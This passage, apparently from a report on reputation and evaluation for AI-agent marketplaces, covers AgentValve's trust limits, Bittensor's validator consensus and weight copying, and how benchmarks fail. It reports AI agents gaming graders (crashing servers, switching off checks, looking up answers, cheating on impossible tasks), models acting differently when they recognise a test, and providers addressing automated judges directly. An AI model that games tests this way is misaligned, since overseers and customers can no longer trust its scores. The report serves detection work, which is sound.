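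Suppose our purchasing agent extends $20 of trust to a law firm's agent, which extends $15 to the translator. A $9 translation then goes through these steps:

1. A search program finds the route, and the contract checks its capacity.
2. The contract sends the translator $9 and reserves $9 on both links. This leaves $11 and $6 available, so a second $9 job over the same route has to wait.
3. If the buyer is satisfied, the contract releases the reservations and adds a direct link worth $9 from the buyer to the translator.
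4. If the buyer gives neutral feedback or none before the deadline, the contract releases the reservations and adds nothing.
5. If the buyer complains, the contract permanently removes the reserved $9 from both links.

The buyer doesn't get its $9 back after a complaint. AgentValve limits further losses, but it is not escrow.

The reservations close the gap left by separate scores. If honest agents extend $20 in total to all of an attacker's identities, they can never have more than $20 at risk with that attacker at one time. This limit stayed the same in tests with up to 10,000 fake identities. Two simpler policies that set spending limits from everyone's positive feedback put 10,000 times as much at risk.

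The limit caps losses at any one moment but not in total, and it depends on buyers noticing bad work. Suppose the translator has $20 of capacity, every translation is wrong, and buyers notice one in ten. Two complaints would reduce its capacity below the $9 price of a translation. By then it will have sold, on average, 20 wrong translations for $180, even if no other buyers leave feedback. If the other buyers leave positive feedback, its capacity grows and the losses can be larger.

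A malicious buyer can also destroy trust between honest agents by buying something through a chain of them and then complaining. AgentValve limits this damage by giving attackers capacity into the honest network only after they have paid honest providers, and by restricting the length of routes. With a maximum of ten links, each dollar paid to honest agents can destroy at most nine dollars of trust between them. This counts payments before any refunds, so the attacker's real cost may be lower. An attacker can also tie up capacity without complaining, by holding each reservation until the deadline and then making another. Zhang and colleagues leave that problem to future work.

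#### What it costs to admit a payment

Admitting a common payment on Ethereum costs $0.04 to $0.21, which is 4 to 21 times the median x402 payment of $0.01. That range is for the cheapest case, a direct link between buyer and provider. A direct link normally comes from an earlier successful purchase, so the range mostly applies to repeat business, where buyers need the least protection. At the same prices, a single route of four links costs $0.07 to $0.36, and eight separate routes of eight links cost $0.67 to $3.36. Positive feedback adds $0.01 to $0.07.

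A four-link route would add 0.8% to 4% to the price of a $9 translation, which a cautious buyer might accept, but even the cheapest admission wouldn't be worth paying for on a one-cent currency lookup. A cheaper blockchain would help, and so would approving one budget for many small purchases instead of approving each payment separately.

Many payments could not get through AgentValve in the current market. The researchers built a graph from payments between owners of ERC-8004 agents on Ethereum from January to August 2026. They assumed that every past payment had earned positive feedback, which favors AgentValve. Even so, the graph had only 1,055 owners, and just 1.8% of ordered pairs had any route between them. Among 100 sampled pairs with a route, AgentValve could admit half of the payments, which were worth up to about $12 each. This suggests that about 1% of payments between randomly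 chosen owners would succeed.

In denser simulated networks, AgentValve admitted nearly every payment when it could split payments across several routes, so the idea may work better in a mature market. The present network is also fragile. Removing its most important link cut off almost 12% of the connected pairs.

### What newcomers lose

A new buyer has no known providers, so Anduin cannot rate anything for it. One payment to a provider is enough to start, but the buyer has to choose that provider some other way, such as from a curated list, as Ramji and colleagues suggest. A new provider has no rating until one of the buyer's co-users pays it, however good its work is. The 813-buyer test provides no evidence about new providers, because it included only those that at least two buyers had already paid.

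An honest newcomer could buy a rating the same way an attacker does, by paying well-known providers from one account and itself from another. The attack costs in the table are therefore also what an honest newcomer would pay to advertise this way. Anduin raises that cost, but it can't distinguish honest providers from dishonest ones.

AgentValve relies on trust roots, which are accounts assumed to be honest that hold the network's first capacity. A new provider pays an explicit, nonrefundable fee and gets an equal amount of capacity from a trust root, if the root has budget left. A new buyer can also make its first purchase through a root, but only from a provider the root already trusts directly. Whoever chooses the roots and sets their budgets therefore has a lot of control over entry, even though anyone can register.

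A $9 fee gives the careful translator enough capacity for one $9 job at a time. The translator earns $1 a job, so it needs nine jobs to recover the fee. This is far easier than recovering the $333 entry fee calculated earlier. But if its buyers never leave feedback and the deadline is one day, it can take only one job a day.

The lower fee also does less to discourage careless work. Skipping the second pass saves the translator $5 and raises the chance of a complaint by 1.5 percentage points. If a complaint destroys $9 of capacity, which the translator can replace for $9, the expected penalty is about 14 cents. AgentValve makes it harder to take a lot of money and disappear, but the translator still has little reason to check its work.

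In all these systems, somebody has to risk using a provider with no record. Kamvar and colleagues programmed the members in their simulations to choose a sender with a score of zero 10% of the time, because newcomers might otherwise never be chosen. Some of those senders were attackers, who harmed the members that tried them. A market could instead pay somebody to test new providers before customers use them.

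## Scoring by validators: the Bittensor network

Bittensor, a network with its own cryptocurrency (TAO), pays people to test providers continuously instead of collecting ratings from customers. It is divided into markets called subnets, each for one kind of work, such as generating text or predicting how proteins fold. According to *Common Risk Factors in Decentralized AI Subnets* (2026), 128 subnets were active in March 2026, when one TAO cost about $345.

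Bittensor calls its providers miners. In a translation subnet, validators would send every miner a German clause, score the English translations and submit the scores to the blockchain. About every 72 minutes, the network uses these scores to pay out newly issued tokens. Miners and validators each get 41% of a subnet's new tokens, and the subnet's owner, who writes the task and the scoring rules, gets 18%. Because the payments are new tokens, a subnet can pay its miners before it has any customers.

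Miners have little reason to answer anyone except validators, because only validators can score them. A buyer therefore has to go through a validator or a service built on the subnet. Bittensor's *Mining*, a guide for new miners, warns that neither side guarantees confidentiality, so our manufacturer shouldn't send its supply contract this way.

### Getting a place and keeping it

A typical subnet has 256 places. Validators can hold up to 64 of them, which leaves at least 192 for miners. Miners pay to register, at a price that rises by 26% with each registration and halves every 72 minutes. By default, the price can't fall below 0.0005 TAO or rise above 100 TAO, which was about 17 cents and $34,500 at the March exchange rate.

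This makes registering many identities expensive if done quickly, but not if done slowly. Suppose a principal wants forty identities on an idle subnet where the price is at its minimum. Registering them all at once would cost about 20 TAO, or $6,900. Registering one every 24 minutes would take 16 hours and cost about $7, because the price falls back to the minimum between registrations. On a busy subnet, other applicants would keep the price up. Once registered, forty identities running the same model could collect forty miners' pay, unless the subnet's scoring rule detects copies.

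When a subnet is full, each new registration removes the lowest earner that is past its protected period. That period is 13.7 hours by default, though many subnets set a longer one. If every participant is still protected, the network removes the lowest earner anyway. Validators take time to notice a newcomer, so it may earn nothing at first, and the default period can be barely enough time to start earning. But dead entries don't accumulate as they do under ERC-8004, as long as enough newcomers register.

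The fee has no further effect once a miner has paid it. Bittensor's *Registration burn* states that a registered miner "has nothing left at stake". Miners keep working because they expect future pay, which depends on the validators' scores.

### How the network combines scores

A validator's influence depends on its stake, the tokens that it and its backers have locked up. Bittensor's *Yuma Consensus* gives the current rule for combining scores:

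1. Each validator *i* divides its total score among the miners, giving miner *j* a share *W*ᵢⱼ. Its own share of all active stake is *S*ᵢ.
2. For each miner, the network finds the consensus score *c*ⱼ, the highest score that validators with at least a fraction κ of the stake support. A validator supports a score if it gave that score or a higher one.
3. The network cuts every score above *c*ⱼ down to *c*ⱼ.
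4. It weights the remaining scores by stake and adds them up to get the miner's rank, *R*ⱼ = Σᵢ *S*ᵢ min(*W*ᵢⱼ, *c*ⱼ).
5. The miner's share of the miners' pay is its rank divided by the sum of all ranks.

The threshold κ is 0.5 by default. Bittensor's *kappa* specifies that subnet owners can't change it, only the network's central governance can.

For example, three validators score one miner. A has 0.45 of the stake and gives 0.2, B has 0.35 and gives 0.3, and C has 0.20 and gives 0.9. Only C supports a score of 0.9. B and C both gave at least 0.3, and their combined 0.55 of the stake is enough to support that score, so the network cuts C's score to 0.3. The miner's rank is 0.45 × 0.2 + 0.35 × 0.3 + 0.20 × 0.3 = 0.255. Without the cut, it would have been 0.375.

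C still has some influence, because A and B disagree. The table shows what happens as C changes its score.

| C's score | Consensus score | Miner's rank |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.16 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.20 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.255 |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.255 |

If C thinks the miner deserves 0.2 but wants to help it, C can raise the miner's rank by more than a quarter by giving it 0.3 or more. A zero from C lowers both the consensus score and the rank. Bittensor's claim that a minority can't lower an honest miner's consensus score is true only if the majority roughly agrees.

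Validators also earn less when their scores are too high. The validators' reward for each miner is split in proportion to each validator's stake times its score, and by default the network uses the reduced scores. C's claim on the reward for this miner is therefore 0.06 / 0.255, or 24%, instead of 48%. Under the standard rule, claims move only a tenth of the way to their new level each round, so validators who spot a good miner early earn more. The mining guide says an established miner will out-earn an identical newcomer until these claims build up. This seems inconsistent with the formula, in which claims affect only validators' pay.

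The developers tested the rule in simulated networks of 512 participants with honest validators holding 60% of the stake. When the honest validators gave miners nearly equal scores, honest miners had to produce 60% of the useful work to stop the attackers from increasing their share of the stake. When the scores varied widely, they had to produce 73%. The developers conclude that under such conditions an attacker who starts with 40% of the stake and at least 30% of the useful work could gradually gain a majority of the stake.

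### Validators who copy instead of testing

Testing miners costs money, and validators used to be able to see each other's scores. A validator could skip the tests, calculate the consensus from the published scores and submit that. Bittensor's *The Weight Copying Problem* acknowledges that the best copiers earned more per token staked than any honest validator. An honest validator's results always differ a little from the consensus, and the rule penalises the difference.

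New validators have another reason to copy. Taostats' *Weight Copying* explains that they need good returns to attract backers but need backers to earn good returns. If many validators copy, a few honest ones do all the testing and the rest repeat their mistakes, so sixty validators may agree on a score when only three have run any tests.

The main remedy is to hide new scores until copying them is no longer useful, a procedure called commit-reveal. Validators submit encrypted scores, and the network decrypts them later. Bittensor's *commit_reveal_weights_enabled* lists commit-reveal as the default for new subnets. The delay is one round (72 minutes) by default, and Bittensor's *commit_reveal_period* allows up to 100 rounds, or five days. A longer delay makes copying harder, but the network then pays miners according to older scores, so a miner that broke down a day ago could still be earning.

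Hiding scores works only if the miners' ranking changes during the delay. Suppose 5% of the total score moves between miners in that time. A copier using the old consensus would keep about 95% of its score after the cuts. An honest validator whose tests put 8% of its score above the consensus would keep about 92%, and would also have paid for the tests. Bittensor says in one place that commit-reveal makes copying impossible, but also says that nothing can prevent it when rankings are too static. It advises subnet owners to set tasks that require miners to keep improving.

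Bittensor has also changed how validators earn. *Amplifying the Weight-copying Penalty in Bittensor* (2024), a working paper from its developers, proposed adjusting validators' claims at a different rate for each miner, to penalise validators who only react to others. According to Bittensor's *Yuma Consensus 3 (YC3) Migration Guide*, a later version of the consensus rule gives each pair of validator and miner its own rate.

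There is little evidence that these changes worked. Before the third version of commit-reveal came out, Mentat Minds' *Weight Copying in Bittensor* called copying a serious problem that took income from honest validators, though it expected the network to survive. According to TAO Daily's *TrustedStake Pledges to Fight Weight Copying*, the staking firm TrustedStake said in August 2025 that the difference in returns between copiers and honest validators had become "negligible". TrustedStake credited both its own system and the protocol changes, but it had an interest in reassuring its customers. A subnet owner can check by calculating what a validator would have earned last month by copying the most recently revealed scores, then comparing that with what the honest validators earned after paying for their tests.

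### Who holds the stake

All of this assumes that no small group controls most of the stake. Lui and Sun (2025) checked this in *Bittensor Protocol*, using 6.66 million daily records from 64 subnets, covering 121,567 wallets between March 2023 and February 2025. In the median subnet, the richest 1% of wallets held about 90% of the stake. In more than half of the subnets, fewer than 1% of wallets could together control a majority of the stake.

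Some of this concentration is expected because most wallets belong to miners, who don't need much stake. But among validators alone, the top 1% held about two-thirds of the stake in the median subnet. The number of independent owners could be even smaller.

Lui and Sun also concluded that the network rewards stake more than quality. Miners' rewards correlated fairly strongly with their stake (0.5 to 0.8) but only weakly with their performance (0.1 to 0.3). This conclusion is weaker than it looks, for two reasons.

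The measure of performance was a miner's "trust", which Bittensor defines as the fraction of its weighted score that remains after the cuts. The miner in the example has a trust of 0.255 / 0.375, or 0.68. Trust measures how much validators agree about a miner rather than how good its work is, so a miner that every validator agrees is nearly useless has a trust of 1.

The correlation between stake and reward may also arise because rewards increase stake. Miners receive their rewards as stake, so those who earn more accumulate more unless they withdraw it. The current pay formula doesn't include a miner's own stake, whereas validators' rewards are deliberately linked to theirs.

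Lui and Sun recalculated past rewards under three alternative rules that paid more for trust. The strongest rule raised the correlation between trust and reward by 0.36, while the other two raised it by 0.04 or less. But paying more for trust would mainly reward miners whose scores are uncontroversial. The recalculation also assumes that nobody would behave differently under the new rules.

Their proposal to cap stake is more promising. Ignoring any stake above the 88th percentile of wallets would raise the share of wallets needed for a majority from 1–2% to about 20%. A large holder could evade the cap by splitting the stake among several wallets. This would mean paying extra registration fees and taking up more validator places, but someone trying to control a subnet might still find it worthwhile. A market that copies this idea should apply the cap to principals rather than to individual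 wallets where it can identify them.

Both authors work at FLock.io, another decentralised AI company. Their data end the day before Bittensor changed how it values subnets, so the figures may not describe the network in 2026.

### Miners who learn the test

Clipping helps against a validator that gives its partner miner a high score, but not against one that gives the miner the test questions, because honest validators will then give the miner high scores too. A miner can also learn the answers without a validator's help.

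*How we stop miners from abusing our incentive mechanism*, by the operators of ORO, a subnet for shopping agents, describes such a case. Agents are supposed to find products that match a shopper's request, but some scored above 90% by returning product IDs that their developers had written into the code. These agents were useless for new requests, but the validators had no reason to disagree about their scores, since the answers were correct.

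ORO argues that the usual solution, a private set of questions, can't last on an open network because the agents' code is public, validators may collude with miners, and every competitor knows a question once the subnet has used it. ORO's operators therefore assume that attackers know how the scoring works, and they recommend combining several defences that fail in different ways. The next section looks at how well private questions work for benchmarks in general.

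Another solution is to set tasks that have no stored answer to leak, such as predicting tomorrow's prices. But a miner can still exploit the way the subnet measures success. Bittensor's *Registration collateral* gives the example of a trading subnet that scores miners by their returns relative to their losses. A miner can get an excellent score for months by doubling its bet after every loss, until one long losing streak wipes it out. By then it has collected its pay, and it can register again under a new key.

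MPost's *Decentralized AI In Action* reports that at one point in 2025, a subnet called BitMind was paying its top contributors up to $18,000 a day. Mark Basa, who runs a dashboard that tracks subnets, told MPost that some subnets had received millions in new tokens "and built very little". Investors' stakes determine how many tokens each subnet gets, so a subnet can receive many without producing much that customers want.

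### Making cheats leave something behind

In 2026, Bittensor introduced registration collateral, which lets a subnet lock part of the registration price instead of keeping all of it. Miners get the locked part back as they earn. If validators decide a miner is cheating, they stop scoring it, so its income ends and the rest of its collateral stays locked. Taostats' *Miner collateral* confirms that the feature is live, but it is off unless a subnet's owner enables it.

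At the same price, collateral can never leave a cheat worse off than a non-refundable fee, and the change Bittensor's developers propose would raise the cheat's profit in their own example. In the trading subnet, a cheat pays 10 TAO to register and earns 80 before its losses expose it, for a profit of 70. The proposal keeps the price at 10 but locks 9 of it as collateral, releasing 0.2 TAO for each TAO earned. The developers say this turns the calculation against the cheat, but the cheat recovers all 9 after earning 45 TAO, so its profit rises to 79.

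Collateral lets a subnet charge a much higher price without driving out honest miners. The price would have to be 96 TAO to remove the cheat's profit, because the cheat would earn 80 and recover 16 before validators stopped scoring it. An honest miner would permanently lose only 9.6 TAO, compared with 80 under an ordinary fee that deters the same cheat. However, the miner would have to raise about $33,000 at TAO's March price and earn 432 TAO before recovering all of its collateral. A later section covers how large deposits need to be in general.

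Collateral also relies on validators noticing the cheating and remembering who did it. The developers tell validators to record miners by key, because the network reassigns a removed miner's place number. A cheater who returns with a new key has to pay the full price again but starts with a clean record.

When the scoring rule itself is flawed, the subnet's owner has to act. Crucible Labs, a validator, expects owners to pause registration when someone discovers an exploit, then document what happened and how they will fix it. It will probably withdraw its scores from a subnet that doesn't pause. Bittensor's *Subnet Code of Conduct (Draft)*, last edited in March 2026, describes a harsher measure in which validators jointly assign all their scores to the owner's key, which causes the network to destroy the miners' pay. This puts pressure on the owner, but honest miners lose their income too.

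### The network in late 2026

Some subnets do have users. According to MPost, Chutes, which runs open models for customers, had 400,000 users and had processed more than 9.1 trillion tokens of text by February 2026. BrandingBuzz.Agency's press release *Distributed AI Takes Center Stage as Exploit Summit Charts Bittensor's Next Chapter* (2026) reports that more than 70 subnet teams met at a conference in Montreal in September, where one of the main themes was how to turn experiments into products that customers use. Paying customers would give the market a check on validators' scores, because miners that do well only on the tests would tend to disappoint them.

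Control of the underlying blockchain remains centralised. Blockworks' *Bittensor Token Transparency Filing* states that the Rao Foundation runs the computers that produce the chain's blocks, and that a group of entities called the Triumvirate holds the keys needed to upgrade it. Bittensor's co-founder Jacob Steeves aims to decentralise it fully by about December 2027. Until that happens, anyone who relies on a Bittensor score also relies on the Triumvirate not to change the rules behind it.

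## How reputation built on automated benchmarks fails

Bittensor pays validators to keep testing its miners. A simpler option is for a market to run each provider through a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks scored automatically or semi-automatically, and show the score on the listing.

Automated benchmarks are attractive mainly because they are cheap. Writing 100 translation tasks at $250 each, the rate used in the earlier estimate for entrance tests, costs $25,000, or $25 per provider if 1,000 providers take the test. The score can be ready the same day. A newcomer with no customers can earn one, whereas ratings and payment histories can't help it. A test can also catch more errors than customers do, since our buyers notice only one wrong translation in ten, while a grader with the right answers can catch them all.

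The entrance tests described earlier only determined who got in. But a score that stays on the listing and brings in work gives providers a reason to raise it, and doing better work is often the most expensive way to do that.

### Leaked questions

SWE-bench Verified, a widely used test of coding agents, consists of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. The agent gets the problem report and the code from before the problem was fixed. It writes its own fix without seeing the tests, and it succeeds if the fixed code passes all of them. The projects are public, so the original fixes can end up in models' training data.

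OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a check for whether models had memorised the benchmark's tasks. GPT-5, which had the answers, spent 15 turns per task trying to get three other models to reveal what they remembered. For some tasks, all three could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the problem. GPT-5 could have given away the answers by accident, so another model checked the strongest cases for this. The audit doesn't report the share of tasks each model had memorised, so nobody can use it to correct old scores by removing those tasks.

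One sign of a leak is an answer containing something the provider could not have learned from the task itself. The tests for one task require a parameter called "edit_only", which the problem report never asks for. GPT-5.2 supplied it and, in its reasoning, mentioned the software version that introduced it. A market can also compare scores on old and new questions of similar difficulty, since a provider that memorised the old ones will do worse on the new ones.

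Agents can also look up answers during the test. On Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, NIST, the US standards agency, found three cases in which GPT-5 solved a puzzle with an answer from the internet, and one in which o3 did. A market that runs the agent on its own machines can prevent this by cutting off the internet. NIST's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* describes the agency's compromise of keeping coding agents fully offline but letting hacking agents install software and visit a few approved sites. Such limits make the test less realistic, because a good programmer would look things up on a real job.

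Keeping the questions private is harder in a marketplace than in a laboratory. A hosted provider sees every question it answers and can store it, as ORO's operators pointed out about Bittensor. Suppose a market draws 100 questions per test from a private pool of 1,000. A provider that enters under ten identities sees about 65% of the pool (1 − 0.9¹⁰). If it works out the correct answers to those questions, an eleventh identity running the translator with 60% accuracy will score about 86%. Using each question only once would prevent this but cost far more. At $250 a question, the pool costs $250,000, or $250 per provider if 1,000 providers share it, while 100 new questions for every test would cost $25,000 per provider.

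### Ten entries and one published score

A provider can also get a high score by luck if it enters often enough and hides its other results. Suppose a translator is right 80% of the time and takes a test of 100 tasks. Chance alone gives its score a standard deviation of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100), or 4 percentage points. If *n* equally good entries have normally distributed luck, the best of them will on average beat its true level by this many standard deviations:

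*E*ₙ = ∫ *x* · *n* φ(*x*) Φ(*x*)ⁿ⁻¹ d*x*

Here φ is the bell curve and Φ(*x*) is the chance that one entry falls below *x*. The integral runs over all *x*. For ten entries, the answer is about 1.5.

| Equal entries | Lead of the best, in standard deviations | Best score on 100 tasks | Best score on 400 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| 2 | 0.56 | 82.3% | 81.1% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 86.2% | 83.1% |
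| 50 | 2.25 | 89.0% | 84.5% |

If the market recommends translators that score at least 85%, this translator has a 13% chance of being recommended with one entry and a 75% chance with ten. The 75% figure assumes that each entry gets different questions or that the model's answers vary from run to run. Otherwise, all ten entries would get the same score.

The best-known dispute about this involves Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard. Visitors type in a question, read answers from two unnamed AI models and vote for the better answer. The site uses the Bradley–Terry model to convert the votes into scores, so that the gap between two AI models' scores predicts how often one beats the other. A 100-point lead corresponds to winning about 64% of the time.

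*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed two million of these contests, covering 243 models. It found that a few companies had tested many private, unnamed variants and could choose to publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 variants on the main leaderboard shortly before it released Llama 4. The researchers saw no private variants from academic laboratories.

They also entered two identical copies of one of their own models, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

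LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the scores of the identical copies had overlapping margins of error, so the gap was statistical noise. That's correct, but a provider that can choose which score to publish can exploit that noise. The software developer Simon Willison complained that LMArena's first public response had skipped this point.

The two sides also disagree about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues' summary gives a gain of about 100 points from testing ten variants, but their main text gives about 50 points from testing twenty. Both figures come from a simulation. LMArena objects that the result depends on how much variation the researchers assumed, and estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

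LMArena's figure is a plausible estimate of the gain from luck alone. With 3,000 votes between evenly matched models, the standard deviation is about 6 points, so the best of fifty equal entries should score roughly 14 points above the average. Real differences between variants can add much more, but *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note criticising the simulation, argues that finding the best variant is part of a benchmark's job, and that the higher score is legitimate if customers get that variant. Luck is still a concern for smaller tests, because 100 tasks leave far more room for it than thousands of votes.

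Both sides had a stake in the dispute, since many of the paper's authors worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and LMArena was defending its own product.

Singh and colleagues recommend publishing every result and limiting each provider to, for example, three private variants at a time. LMArena instead planned that if a provider had tested more than ten variants in parallel, the released model's score would be labeled "provisional" until it had collected 2,000 fresh votes. A limit per provider won't work where providers can easily create new identities. Retesting the chosen model on fresh data works better because luck in the first test doesn't carry over to the second.

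In the translation example, a provider needs about eight entries on average to reach 85% once, and about sixty if it has to reach 85% again on new questions. The market pays for one more test per successful entrant, and a sharp drop in score on the retest is a sign that the first score was selected from several entries.

### Graders that get it wrong

OpenAI had already cleaned up SWE-bench in 2024, when three engineers reviewed each of 1,699 problems and the company kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. For the 2026 audit, at least six engineers reviewed each of the 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model didn't solve consistently in 64 attempts. The company concluded that 59.4% of these had serious flaws.

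The most common flaw, found in 35.5% of the audited problems, was a test that accepted only one way of writing the repair. One test loads a function called "get_annotation", a name that isn't in the problem report, so a correct repair that uses another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that weren't specified in the report.

These percentages apply only to hard problems. They come to about 82 flawed tasks, or 16% of the whole benchmark if none of the other 362 tasks is flawed. An agent that solved every sound task and none of the flawed ones would score about 84%. The best published score was 80.9%, which left hardly any room for honest improvement. A provider could gain more if its model remembered what the flawed tests required.

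OpenAI then recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and later audited it too. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, software flagged 286 of its 731 public tasks for closer study. A review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgment, found 200 broken tasks, and a separate review by five engineers per task found 249. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken and has withdrawn its recommendation. The true share could be higher, because neither review covered the 445 tasks that the software hadn't flagged.

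Some of the flaws in SWE-bench Pro also let bad work through. The engineers judged inadequate tests, which accept incomplete repairs, to be the main problem in 9.4% of the tasks. The best models' scores, which reached 80.3%, are further evidence. If 30% of the tasks are broken, passing every sound task would give a score of only 70%, so these models must also have passed at least a third of the broken ones.

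The same thing could happen to our legal translators. A grader that compares each answer with one reference translation may reject a correct clause because it uses "hold harmless" where the reference has "indemnify". The operator should review any task that nearly all good providers fail, or that weak providers pass more often than strong ones.

This kind of review is expensive. Having five engineers check each of 286 tasks means 1,430 reviews, which would cost $71,500 if each took an hour at $50 an hour. Using AI agents for the first pass makes it cheaper. In OpenAI's audit, they found many of the same problems as the engineers, although they were less likely to call a task broken. A small market could start by inviting providers to appeal marks they think are wrong, but they would almost never report graders that are too generous.

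### Passing without doing the work

Even a benchmark with secret questions may reward an agent that finds a way around the task. Hamin and Edelman call this evaluation cheating and define it as exploiting a gap between what a test is meant to measure and how it works in practice. They searched old test logs at NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and found that some agents had looked up solutions (solution contamination) and others had satisfied the automatic grader without doing the task as intended (grader gaming).

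The clearest example of agents gaming a grader came from CVE-Bench, where an agent has to attack a server through a specified security hole. Some agents crashed the server instead, and the grader counted this as a successful attack. At least 4.8% of the logs contained such a success. On SWE-bench Verified, the corresponding figures were at least 0.1% for looking up newer code and at least 0.2% for switching off checks.

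Those rates come from models tested by late 2025 that had no stake in the result. A provider whose income depends on its score might try much harder. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests how far such a provider could get. It introduces BenchJack, an AI agent that inspects a benchmark for ways to raise the score without solving any of its tasks. BenchJack reported 219 separate flaws and achieved near-perfect scores on nine of ten popular agent benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro.

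This shows what is possible, not how many published scores are fake. BenchJack could study the grader's code first, which an ordinary entrant may not be able to do. But marketplaces often rely on public benchmarks because they're free, and a determined seller can study the code of those too.

Repairs helped only where the original design was sound. One round stopped nearly all of the original tricks, but when BenchJack tried again, the share of vulnerable tasks had fallen by more than half on only four benchmarks. Up to three rounds of repairs brought the share below 10% on those four, and to zero on two of them. On several others, the agent and the grader shared an environment, and the researchers concluded that these benchmarks need a redesign. Even on the two that reached zero, a different attacker might find vulnerabilities that BenchJack missed.

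A benchmark result can depend almost entirely on how the tester counts cheating. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models, tried to measure the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of software task, in hours of skilled human work, that it completes half of the time. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same setup.

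| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR doesn't consider any of these a robust measurement. Leaving out the cheating attempts removes all the data for several of the long tasks, which is why the second interval is so wide. Counting those attempts as failures may understate what the model can do, since it might have solved some of the tasks if it had been unable to cheat. For a marketplace, though, counting them as failures is right, because a customer who orders a repair hasn't received one if the work only tricks the tests.

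A model may also recognise a test and behave better than it would for a customer, which no improvement to the grader will reveal.

#### Reading what the agent did

The remedy for grader gaming is to read the transcript, the record of each step the agent took. NIST has several language models read each transcript and rate, from 1 to 10, their confidence that the agent cheated. It reports cases where the average is at least 5. The models did better once they also had the intended solution and examples of what does and doesn't count as cheating. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering tasks, used language models to read every attempt and people to check each finding. It counts an attempt as cheating only if the agent's commands show it, because the amount of visible reasoning varies greatly between models.

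Having three reviewers read a 100,000-token transcript costs $1.50 at $5 per million tokens. Reviewing a 100-task test this way costs $150, which is more than the average x402 provider earned in five months.

An easier way to detect cheating is to include a few tasks that no model can solve honestly. NIST describes a study that built "impossible" versions of common benchmarks, on which some leading models cheated in most cases. More capable models generally cheated more. Any pass on such a task is a warning sign, and checking for one takes almost no effort.

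A transcript of an agent's steps is only as reliable as whoever records it. If the agent runs on the provider's computers, the marketplace operator can see the answer but not the steps, so a dishonest provider can fake the log. The operator then has to either check the answers more carefully or test the agent on machines it controls, which many providers will refuse because they don't want to hand over their software.

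### Language models as judges

A fixed test can't measure how good a translation of a whole contract is. A marketplace operator can instead have a lawyer or, for a few cents, a second language model grade it, but these judges favor some features that are unrelated to quality.

Models used as judges may favour whichever answer comes first, the longer answer, or an answer from their own model family. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) adds that they often prefer assertive statements even when the facts are wrong. The translation with the reversed clause 14 would do well with such a judge because it was fluent and assertive.

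*When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) puts the effect of order at 5–15%, length at 10–20% and family at 10–25%. These ranges are too wide to be much use for correcting a particular score. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) found that judges that handle images as well as text are even more susceptible to length than to order. It tested for length by comparing an answer with a wordier version that meant the same thing. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that the effect of length differs between model families, so a correction for one judge may be wrong for another.

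Order bias is the easiest of these to fix. Suppose a judge picks the first of two equally good translations 60% of the time. A newcomer whose translations always come second will win 40% of its comparisons. If the judge sees every pair in both orders and the market averages the results, the newcomer wins 50%. This doubles the number of calls to the judge. A person can review any verdict that flips when the order changes.

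To counter a judge's preference for its own model family, the market can use a judge from a different family than the providers being compared, but this is difficult when the providers use models from every major family. To counter a preference for longer answers, it can tell the judge to ignore length, then test whether it does by submitting padded copies of old answers. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* also suggests letting the judge answer "Unknown" when it lacks evidence, and comparing its verdicts with experts' before trusting it. Having experts check 100 verdicts at ten minutes each would cost about $830 at $50 an hour, and more if the experts are lawyers.

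If a marketplace publishes its automated judge's instructions, providers can include the phrases those instructions reward or address the judge directly in their answers. Hiding the instructions makes both harder, but honest providers then can't tell what the marketplace rewards.

### One model, two scores

A benchmark score depends on both the model and its harness, the software that gives the model its tasks, tools and memory. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games without instructions, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

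The lower score came from ARC Prize's Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models and lets a model keep only the notes it writes down. The higher one came from the Provider Adapter harness, which also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations. Even with its reasoning setting at "none", Astra scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter harness, 34 points more than with the Standard harness at the maximum reasoning setting.

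OpenAI had already reported a similar effect for an older model in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). When Astra launched, news reports still compared its 99.9% with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, which includes TNW's own coverage among them. The 7.8% came from the Standard harness, so the comparison combined the improvement from the model with the improvement from the harness.

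Which score matters depends on what the buyer gets. A buyer who connects the model to their own software could get a result nearer to 62.7%, unless that software manages memory as well as OpenAI's does. A complete agent includes the provider's harness, so the market should test the agent as sold. ARC Prize now publishes both scores with clear labels. For Astra, the two runs cost about $45,000 together, which few marketplaces could spend on one listing.

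### When everyone scores near the top

A test also stops being useful when too many providers do well on it, which is called saturation. The best score on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A market that used it to measure quality would have needed a replacement in less than a year, even if none of its tasks had been broken.

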